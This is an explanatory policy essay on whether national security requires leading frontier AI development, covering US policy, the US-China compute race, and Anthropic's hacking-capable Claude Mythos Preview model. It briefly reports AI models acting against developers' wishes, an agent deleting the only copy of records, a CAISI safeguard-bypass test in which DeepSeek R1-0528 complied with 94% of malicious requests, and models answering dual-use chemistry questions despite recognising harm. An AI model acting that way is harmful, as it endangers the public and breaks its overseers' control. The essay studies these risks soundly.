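# Does national security require leading frontier AI development with domestic models under public and private oversight?

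## The claim and its five premises

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The most capable models now write software, answer scientific questions and find security flaws in other programs, and only a handful of companies can build them. Many officials and AI executives have concluded from this that a state's national security requires its own developers to lead the world in the most capable AI models, with both government and industry overseeing the work.

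The claim has wide support in Washington. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, describe a bipartisan consensus that American security "requires the United States to remain on the cutting edge" of AI. They accept this but reject a further claim often made with it, that the country must depend on its leading companies and leave them unrestrained because any restraint would let China win. They would have government own some data centres and models and regulate the private industry like a public utility. Other critics go further and argue that racing for capability endangers the country doing it by making accidents and misuse more likely.

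### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses a looser definition that includes models "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks, which are standardised tests. China's best models meet the looser definition more easily than the strict one.

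A *domestic model* is one built by a private or public developer under the state's own jurisdiction. The *lead* is how far one country's best models are ahead of a rival's, usually measured in months. *Compute* means the chips and computing time needed to train and run models, and the need for it keeps most countries from competing. *Promote and Protect America’s AI Advantage* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a projection that within five years, training one leading model would draw about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce.

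Training a model produces a long list of numbers called its weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an *open-weight model*, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

*Accident risk* is the chance of harm that no one intended. Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) to delete duplicate files, and the agent deletes the only copy of the customer records. Accident risk also covers a model that acts against its developer's wishes. *Misuse risk* is the chance that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as a swindler who has a chatbot write a convincing fake message from the victim's bank. The stakes are larger in national security, where an agent could operate out of control in a power company's network,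 or a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon.

*Public oversight* means that government tests, reviews, restricts or owns AI development. *Private oversight* means controls run by the developer, its board, or auditors and evaluators outside government.

### The five premises

The argument for the claim needs five things to be true:

1. Frontier capability matters greatly to security.
2. A state can keep a lead and use it.
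3. The models must be domestic.
4. Oversight can contain the risks without losing the lead.
5. Pursuing the lead does not add more risk than it removes.

If the first premise is false, a lead in AI is a commercial advantage, like a lead in film or pharmaceuticals. The second premise fails if rivals catch up within weeks, or if the armed forces take years to adopt the capabilities that the lead provides. Rivals can catch up through their own research, by stealing weights, or by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities). If an ally's models would serve national security just as well, the state needs strong models but does not need to lead in building them.

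Premises 4 and 5 concern the downsides of pursuing the lead. Oversight involves a tradeoff, since slow and thorough testing may catch more dangers but also give away more of the lead. Premise 5 compares the danger the lead averts with the danger created by a capability race, a contest in which each developer or state speeds up because it expects the others to. Even with fairly good oversight, the race could create more danger than the lead averts, in which case a state could win and still be less safe than if nobody had raced.

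The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all five together about a 33% chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The premises are not really independent, and this raises the figure. For instance, oversight that works makes premise 5 easier to believe. Still, a person can find every premise plausible and have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

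When a premise fails, a weaker claim often survives, most commonly that national security "benefits from" a lead in AI rather than "requires" one. The weaker claim means that a lead helps, perhaps alongside better network defences or an agreement with rivals, while the stronger one means that nothing else would be enough. The 2024 memorandum uses both forms. It says that leadership in responsible AI development "benefits United States national security" by enabling military and intelligence applications, economic growth and protection from strategic surprise, and elsewhere that the country "must lead the world's development" of safe AI. The reasons it gives support the weaker claim better than the stronger one.

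Leading is also different from having access to strong models. A state without a frontier developer can rent a foreign model, and a state with the best developers can fail to get their models to its own officials. The United States has had the second problem, and in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to the national security workforce.

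### The claim in US policy

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals, published its final report in 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the largest breakthroughs, and they called $40 billion for federal AI research a modest down payment. They paired their call for leadership with a separate demand that soldiers and intelligence officers have access to the best technology in the world.

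The commission's strategy went beyond its slogan. In NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commissioners judged that the United States was ahead but that China had a reasonable chance of overtaking it within a decade. They recommended a stronger government role without a state-directed economy, and a regular high-level dialogue with China about emerging technologies.

The commissioners wrote about AI in general, but by October 2024 the White House was writing about the most advanced models. Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard*, wrote that keeping US leadership in those models would be "vital for our national security in coming years". In his memorandum, issued the same day, Biden named both deliberate misuse and accidents as risks and told the Commerce Department to lead voluntary tests of frontier models before release. The tests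 were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's capacity to act on its own. The White House expected this testing to help preserve American leadership, which is the most optimistic version of premise 4.

In January 2025, analysts at CNAS made nearly the whole claim in one short paper. They wanted the United States to build breakthrough models at home and widen the gap with China. They also wanted the government to test the most compute-intensive models and to have explicit authority to keep dangerous ones from adversaries.

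President Trump's administration kept the aim but changed the tone. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*. Yet the plan does not treat having the best models as enough. Its full text, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), locates the bottleneck in slow adoption by large organisations rather than in a shortage of good models or tools. In June 2026, a commission with members from Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic came to a similar view. Its report, the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), calls a strategy of frontier development alone "insufficient" and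 ranks adoption as an equal priority. These companies sell AI, so this is partly advice to buy more of it, but it also bears on premise 2, because a lead in AI can't protect anyone if nobody uses the technology.

Trump's memorandum of June 2026 replaced Biden's. The White House promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary and directed agencies to ensure that no company could switch off or degrade a model the military depends on. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. This is a fair reading of the priorities, but Trump kept requirements to test the systems that national security agencies adopt.

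### Who builds frontier models and who tests them

As of December 2026, three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest publicly available models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 3 December, with a score of 368 on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model was Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures exclude unreleased models and depend on the index used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) cited a different index from the same tester in October, which placed Kimi two points above the OpenAI and Google flagships of the time and three below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

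The US government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's memorandum put in charge of the voluntary tests. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. The term usually means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most tasks. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call it more aspirational than accurate.

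In one example of such testing, CAISI and the company Scale AI developed a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models were right about half the time and the best of them about two-thirds of the time. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway.

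Outsiders can see only part of this system. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined in November to hand over key documents about the framework.

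### Leaders, followers and everyone else

Only one state can lead at a time. If security required leading, every other state would be insecure by definition, so the claim must mean something different depending on who makes it.

For the United States, the claim is an argument for keeping its lead, and the open questions are how long that lead will last and how much of it the country can give up for the sake of caution. China is close behind, and from its position the same reasoning makes America's lead the threat and supports overtaking it. Each government can point to the other's efforts as proof that it must go faster, so the claim helps to produce the race that premise 5 is about.

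Most states have no frontier developer and no prospect of one soon, so they have to decide whose models to use and on what terms. The White House wants to export American AI to allies, which is awkward because those allies would do without domestic models while the United States insists on its own. They also have more reason to worry that a supplier could switch a model off, since their supplier answers to a foreign government. Open weights partly solve this problem, because a state can run a downloaded model on its own machines for as long as it likes. For now, though, the strongest open-weight model comes from China, and a government that adopts it has to check a foreign developer's work for hidden flaws.

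### Ten cases

Ten cases, most of them American and from 2026, put the premises to the test.

| Case | Premise it tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 | 1 and 2: why a lead would matter, and whether it can last |
| Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability | 1: what a state gains from having a capability first |
| Kimi, Moonshot's open-weight series | 2: how long a lead over China lasts |
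| A mathematical model of a race between two developers | 5: whether racing adds risk |
| The AI agent incidents of 2026 | 4: whether developers can control their own systems |
| Proposals for a government-built superintelligence | 3 and 4: domestic development with the state as owner |
| Executive Order 14409 | 4: government review before release |
| The US government's actions against Anthropic | 3: whether a domestic developer is a dependable one |
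| The White House Accord | 4: oversight by the companies themselves |
| Proposed laws to slow or license frontier development | 4 and 5: what restraint costs, and what it prevents |

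## Anthropic's 2028 scenarios and the case for a lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, is the fullest case yet for staying ahead of China in AI. It describes two ways the rivalry could stand in 2028 and argues that policymakers' actions in 2026 will determine the outcome. The paper bears on premise 1 because it lists what a state could do with the best models, and on premise 2 because it explains how the United States could extend and keep its lead.

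### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic expects that by 2028 AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". In its hopeful scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by then, and the gap is growing. If an American company releases a much stronger model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American security teams use the time to close holes in their networks before Chinese hackers can exploit them. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and the lead attracts allies and scientists, who help extend it.

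In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and its hackers get further into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI abroad, which gives Beijing influence over the markets that depend on it. All of this could happen without China overtaking the United States. Anthropic fears that a small American lead would bring no security advantage at all, and the lead was already small in May 2026, when Anthropic described it as "at least several months".

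To bring about the hopeful scenario, Anthropic wants policies that tighten export controls, punish Chinese labs for distillation, and promote exports of American AI. Export controls stop American and allied companies from selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent banned chips in Southeast Asian data centres, because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not done so by May.

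### What a lead would be for

The military argument comes closest to premise 1. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces already use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. It expects a government that gains a new capability in targeting or hacking to field it "in weeks, not years". Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He points out that Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where developing and testing weapons now takes only that long. Ding has studied more than ten technologies that, like AI, have uses across the economy, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through new weapons.

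Anthropic and Ding may both be right, about different uses. An army that wants AI to run its supply lines has to change how thousands of people work, but a hacking team can use a better model almost as soon as it gets one. Anthropic's own example of a dangerous capability is Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws. Premise 1 is therefore much stronger for hacking than for most of what armed forces do, at least when the lead is only a year or two.

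Anthropic also worries about repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch, censor and arrest others, which has limited how much repression they could carry out. Powerful AI could remove that limit, and China already exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. This is a serious reason to fear such governments having powerful AI, but a weaker reason to expect an American lead to help. China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang with facial recognition and biometric data, neither of which needs a frontier model. If American models are 18 months ahead, Chinese police get each new tool 18 months later, unless the lead also gives Washington a way to prevent that.

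In the longer run, Anthropic also expects strong models to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI extends to other technologies that matter to security. It expects the countries that build the best systems to set the rules and norms for everyone. Ding doubts that the world will divide neatly into American AI and Chinese AI. The American company Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

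### Time for caution and for talks

Anthropic also argues that a long lead makes AI development safer. If Chinese labs are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A country with a long lead can take time to test and regulate its models and still be ahead.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that in late November Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI that improves itself. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days that separated the best Chinese open-weight model from Claude in December, but only about a ninth of a 12-month lead.

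Anthropic also has some evidence that safety depends on who leads. Only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for comparable American models.

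A lead over China relieves only the pressure from China. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also compete with one another, and if one of them spent six months on extra testing, it would lose customers to the other two, however far behind Moonshot was. None of Anthropic's three policies would require an American company to use any of the lead to be more cautious. In the hopeful scenario the lead keeps growing, which is hard to reconcile with companies slowing down to test. The case for a lead works only if the government or the companies agree on rules for using the time it provides.

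Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, because the lead gives it influence. Ding replies that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if a future agreement relied on chips that can verify how their owners use them. He allows that the controls may be justified anyway but thinks Anthropic should acknowledge this drawback. He is also unconvinced that a large lead produces safer outcomes, and cites a mathematical model in which extra competitors sometimes reduce the danger. A two-year lead could make an agreement harder to reach, because the government that is behind has good reason to refuse terms that would keep it there, and the one ahead may see little need to offer any.

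### From chips to months

Anthropic bases its confidence that the United States can reach a lead of 12 to 24 months on the US advantage in compute. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projects Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. Anthropic does not name either study in its text.

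The Huawei percentages are forecasts of output that compare two manufacturers, not two countries. Nvidia sells chips around the world, Google and Amazon make their own, and Chinese labs use smuggled or rented American chips. The 11-fold estimate compares the compute each country could use, so it is the better guide to premise 2. It is much smaller than the 25-fold and 50-fold gaps that the Huawei percentages imply, even though it assumes the tighter controls Anthropic is asking for.

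National compute totals are an imperfect guide to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A country with an eleventh of its rival's compute could narrow the gap at the frontier by giving most of what it has to one or two labs.

How many months of lead a compute advantage provides also depends on how fast training methods improve, because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that this requirement falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold a year, based on models from 2012 to 2023, and puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 at between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

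Suppose a Chinese lab always has an eleventh of an American lab's compute and learns of new methods as soon as they appear. It can match a given American model once better methods have cut the compute needed to do so to an eleventh. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, this takes ln 11 / ln *g* years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Source of the estimate | Time to match a given American model |
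|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Older study cited by MIRI | 26 months |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI | 16 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low estimate | 10 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high estimate | 7 months |

An 11-fold advantage amounts to a lead of 16 months under Epoch AI's estimate, well within Anthropic's range, but less than a year under either of MIRI's. If the Chinese lab doubled its compute every year and methods improved sixfold a year, it would catch up with that model in just under 12 months. If new methods took half a year to reach China, it would need longer.

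Some methods also work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run four times as efficient. A lab with less compute would then gain less from the same discovery, and the American lead would last longer than the table suggests.

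The underlying estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and warns against trusting any particular number. The compute figures are consistent with a lead of 12 to 24 months, but also with one half as long.

### Kaplan on compute and methods

In its May paper, Anthropic attributes most past gains in AI capability to greater use of compute. But seven months later, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan (2026) made this claim in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies set common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of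 its training.

His evidence includes how little compute recent models needed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records. About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do 10^26 operations in three months at 40% of their top speed, and the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would probably hold more chips than that. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the training total includes the later stages. A reply to that post notes that Kaplan said "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

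Faisal cites Kaplan's figures on the gains from better methods. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of error in predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan credits large gains of this kind to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

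This makes premise 2 harder to defend. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but methods can spread abroad through published papers, employees who change jobs, or distillation. If methods drive most of the progress, export controls on chips protect the less important part of the lead.

Anthropic anticipates part of this objection. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments take compute, so a country with more chips should also make more discoveries. Kaplan agrees that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a simple formula for the relationship, taken from another researcher, in which

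software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With equal labour and 11 times the compute, American labs would progress about 2.9 times as fast as Chinese labs (11^0.45 ≈ 2.9). This large advantage becomes a lead only to the extent that American companies keep their discoveries to themselves, since a method that reaches Chinese labs within weeks speeds up both countries.

### Whether a lead compounds

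Anthropic's most ambitious claim is that a lead in frontier AI is self-reinforcing. Frontier models increasingly help build their successors, so the country with the best models should improve them fastest.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, looked for this effect in its own work. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the lab's AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automatic, but humans remained involved. According to the report's programming figures, cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than three quarters of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Speeding up one part of a job also has limited effect on the whole. If programming took a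 fifth of a research project's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would go only 25% faster.

The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed in an interview published on 29 November. The News International reports that he described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to research without speeding up progress, for instance if each new advance also takes more work. The October report deserves more weight because it addresses acceleration directly, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking generally about a company whose products he promotes. Still, the situation may have changed by late November, when Google was releasing nearly one Gemini 4 model a week.

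Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November that AI had sped up the company's progress considerably. But Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, not the 80% METR attributed to it, after allowing for the extra research compute that Anthropic had reason to add. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects that Anthropic got a one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year after OpenAI did. If so, Anthropic was catching up, and the speed-up would not compound.

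Even if AI accelerates research, the leading country keeps the benefit only if its rivals cannot use the same models. Anthropic complains that Chinese labs already use American models in their own AI research. A company that sells its best model widely shares some of the acceleration with rivals, but holding the model back would limit the worldwide adoption that Anthropic also wants.

Faster progress would make a lead more valuable even if the lead never grew longer. If AI starts improving twice as fast, a six-month lead means the same difference in ability as a 12-month lead did before. This supports premise 2 without any compounding, but it also means that a six-week delay for testing gives up twice as much progress.

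### The argument without Anthropic

Anthropic sells frontier models, and all three policies it proposes would help its business. Tighter chip controls would hold back competitors, action against distillation would make its products harder to copy, and export promotion would bring it customers. Ding adds that many of the people best placed to criticise the paper now work for Anthropic or hope to. This is a reason to ask how much of the argument can be supported without relying on the company's word, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

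A good part of the case for a lead holds up without Anthropic's 2028 scenarios. CNAS analysts, who don't sell AI models, had already called in January 2025 for the United States to widen its gap with China. The most defensible version of their position needs no prediction about 2028, because it rests on hacking, where a new capability is useful almost at once. A Chinese lab that reached such a capability first might have to share what it found with its government, because Chinese rules require companies to report some software flaws. Ding grants that this worry has "some validity", although he finds the rules ambiguous. On this view, even a few months' lead is worth having, because it lets defenders repair their software before attackers have an equally good model. This supports the weaker claim that security benefits from a lead, but it does not show that the lead must last two years or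 that better defences could not do the same job.

Ding's strongest objection is about timing. If AI takes a decade or more to change economies and armed forces, as earlier technologies did, national power will depend on who adopts it best, and a lead of some months at the frontier will matter little. He doubts that China would adopt AI better than the United States, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate despite the country's strong cloud companies. Over a decade, chip controls could also backfire by pushing China to build an advanced chip industry that the United States cannot restrict. Anthropic answers that China was spending heavily on chips long before the controls began and still cannot make enough good ones.

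Ding also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the company now says 2028. But he spends little time on the possibility that AI breaks the historical pattern. He accepts that recursive self-improvement could speed up both AI's capabilities and their spread, but responds by citing an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built software with AI and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. The experiment fairly reflects the tools those engineers had, but it is weak evidence about models that improve as quickly as Anthropic expects. The case for chip controls is much stronger if Anthropic is right about the speed of change than if Ding is, and Washington has to decide on them before anyone knows which of them is right.

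## Claude Mythos Preview and the value of having a capability first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because of how well it could hack. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it first to organisations that could use it to repair important software. This is the most concrete evidence yet on premises 1 and 2, because an American developer reached a dangerous capability first and tried to use that lead to improve security.

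### What the model could do

To break into a system through its software, a hacker has to find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to do something the software's makers never intended, such as taking over the computer. Both steps used to require rare expertise. Mythos Preview did both, mostly without human guidance. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers have since fixed both flaws.

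The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls it a step up over earlier models in a field already improving quickly. The model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks from start to finish, although it completed one in only three of ten attempts.

Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. Any company that makes its AI better at programming should therefore expect it to get better at hacking too, whether or not the company wants that.

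### Who got access

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose organisations whose software makes up a large share of what attackers could target. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

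All 11 launch partners are headquartered in the United States, but a hospital in Kenya that uses Firefox gets the same security update as a bank in New York. For this kind of defence, a country without frontier models can gain a good deal from another country's lead if the leader shares its fixes.

### Firefox before and after

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has the clearest before-and-after figures. It fixed an average of 21.5 security flaws a month in 2025. Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April* gives 61 for February 2026, 76 for March and 423 for April. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found 271 of the April flaws, and that 180 of those were serious enough that a user could be exposed to attack just by visiting a malicious web page.

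The model accounts for only part of the increase. Without the 271 flaws it found, Mozilla would still have fixed 152 in April, twice as many as in March and seven times the 2025 monthly average. Fixes had already risen sharply by February, when Mozilla was using an earlier Claude model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits other AI models and says the company's engineers became much better at directing the models and filtering out false alarms.

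The figures also don't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented. Willison notes that Firefox's existing defences blocked many of the AI's attempts to exploit it. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old, and attackers might have taken years more to find them or never found them.

### More flaws than anyone could fix

In an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, the company reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. It gave no total for how many they had fixed. The figures for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, are more detailed:

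| Serious flaws in open-source software, as of 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by reviewers, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious in those checks | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be fixed | 75 |

If the unchecked flaws were as likely to be real as the checked ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of them. The count of fixes was early, since maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

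Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been less serious on average, but the comparison suggests that defenders lacked people to make repairs more than they lacked frontier capability. This weakens premise 1 as it applies to defence. A state might gain as much security by paying programmers to repair open-source software as by having the best model a few months early.

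### How big the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review, separates finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. It combines about 15 tests, most of which measure how well models develop exploits. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

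The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 organisations with public records, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given defenders up to $100 million worth of AI use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had reportedly used several AI tools before Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter most.

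A defender mainly needs to find and fix flaws, while an attacker also needs working exploits, the area where Mythos Preview made its clearest advance. Having such a model first is therefore probably worth more to an attacker than to a defender. If so, the security value of an American lead would come more from keeping rivals from attacking with the capability first than from the repairs Americans make in the meantime.

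### How long the head start lasted

It is uncertain when other developers caught up with Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was close to an early version but clearly behind the one that partners received in April. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, plausibly closed the gap. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to only a few trusted partners at the government's request. This suggests that officials had similar worries about the model, but not that it was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

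| Event in 2026 | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Mythos 5, a slightly stronger hacker (9 June) | 63 |
| OpenAI gives selected partners GPT-5.6 (26 June) | 80 |
| The government clears GPT-5.6 for broad release (8 July) | 92 |
| Moonshot releases the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | About 200 |

The head start over other American developers lasted about 12 weeks if GPT-5.6 was as good as Mythos Preview, or until about November if competitors followed the earlier trend. Partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, which makes the head start slightly longer in either case.

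A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models took six or seven months to catch up with Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind Claude in general ability, so it had probably passed Mythos Preview by October, although general ability is only a rough guide to hacking ability.

A 12-week head start is slightly shorter than the usual 90 days for fixing a single flaw. Maintainers could fix much of what Anthropic reported early on, but a flaw the model found in June might still be unfixed when competitors' models could find it too. Users then have to install each fix, which can take months more.

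### The PHP emergency

A crisis in October that did not involve Mythos Preview showed what can happen when a head start ends. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. AI companies reviewed its code in August and drew serious attention to two flaws that could let an attacker run programs on a website's server without logging in. PHP's developers had known about one of them since a 2024 audit. Greig (2026) recounts in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the small security team had put off a fix because it couldn't agree on one and feared that the wrong choice would break other software.

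OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. That may well be true, but attackers acted before the patches came out. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's finding that someone tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before they were published. It is unclear how the attacker learned of them. On 21 October, exploits were circulating 12 hours before the patches were released, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, notes that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

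The damage was smaller than many had feared. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the security firm GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks by 29 October. Attackers generally had to adapt their exploits to each kind of target, which limited mass attacks. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The low count isn't enough to tell, because the warnings and the shutdowns may have prevented some attacks.

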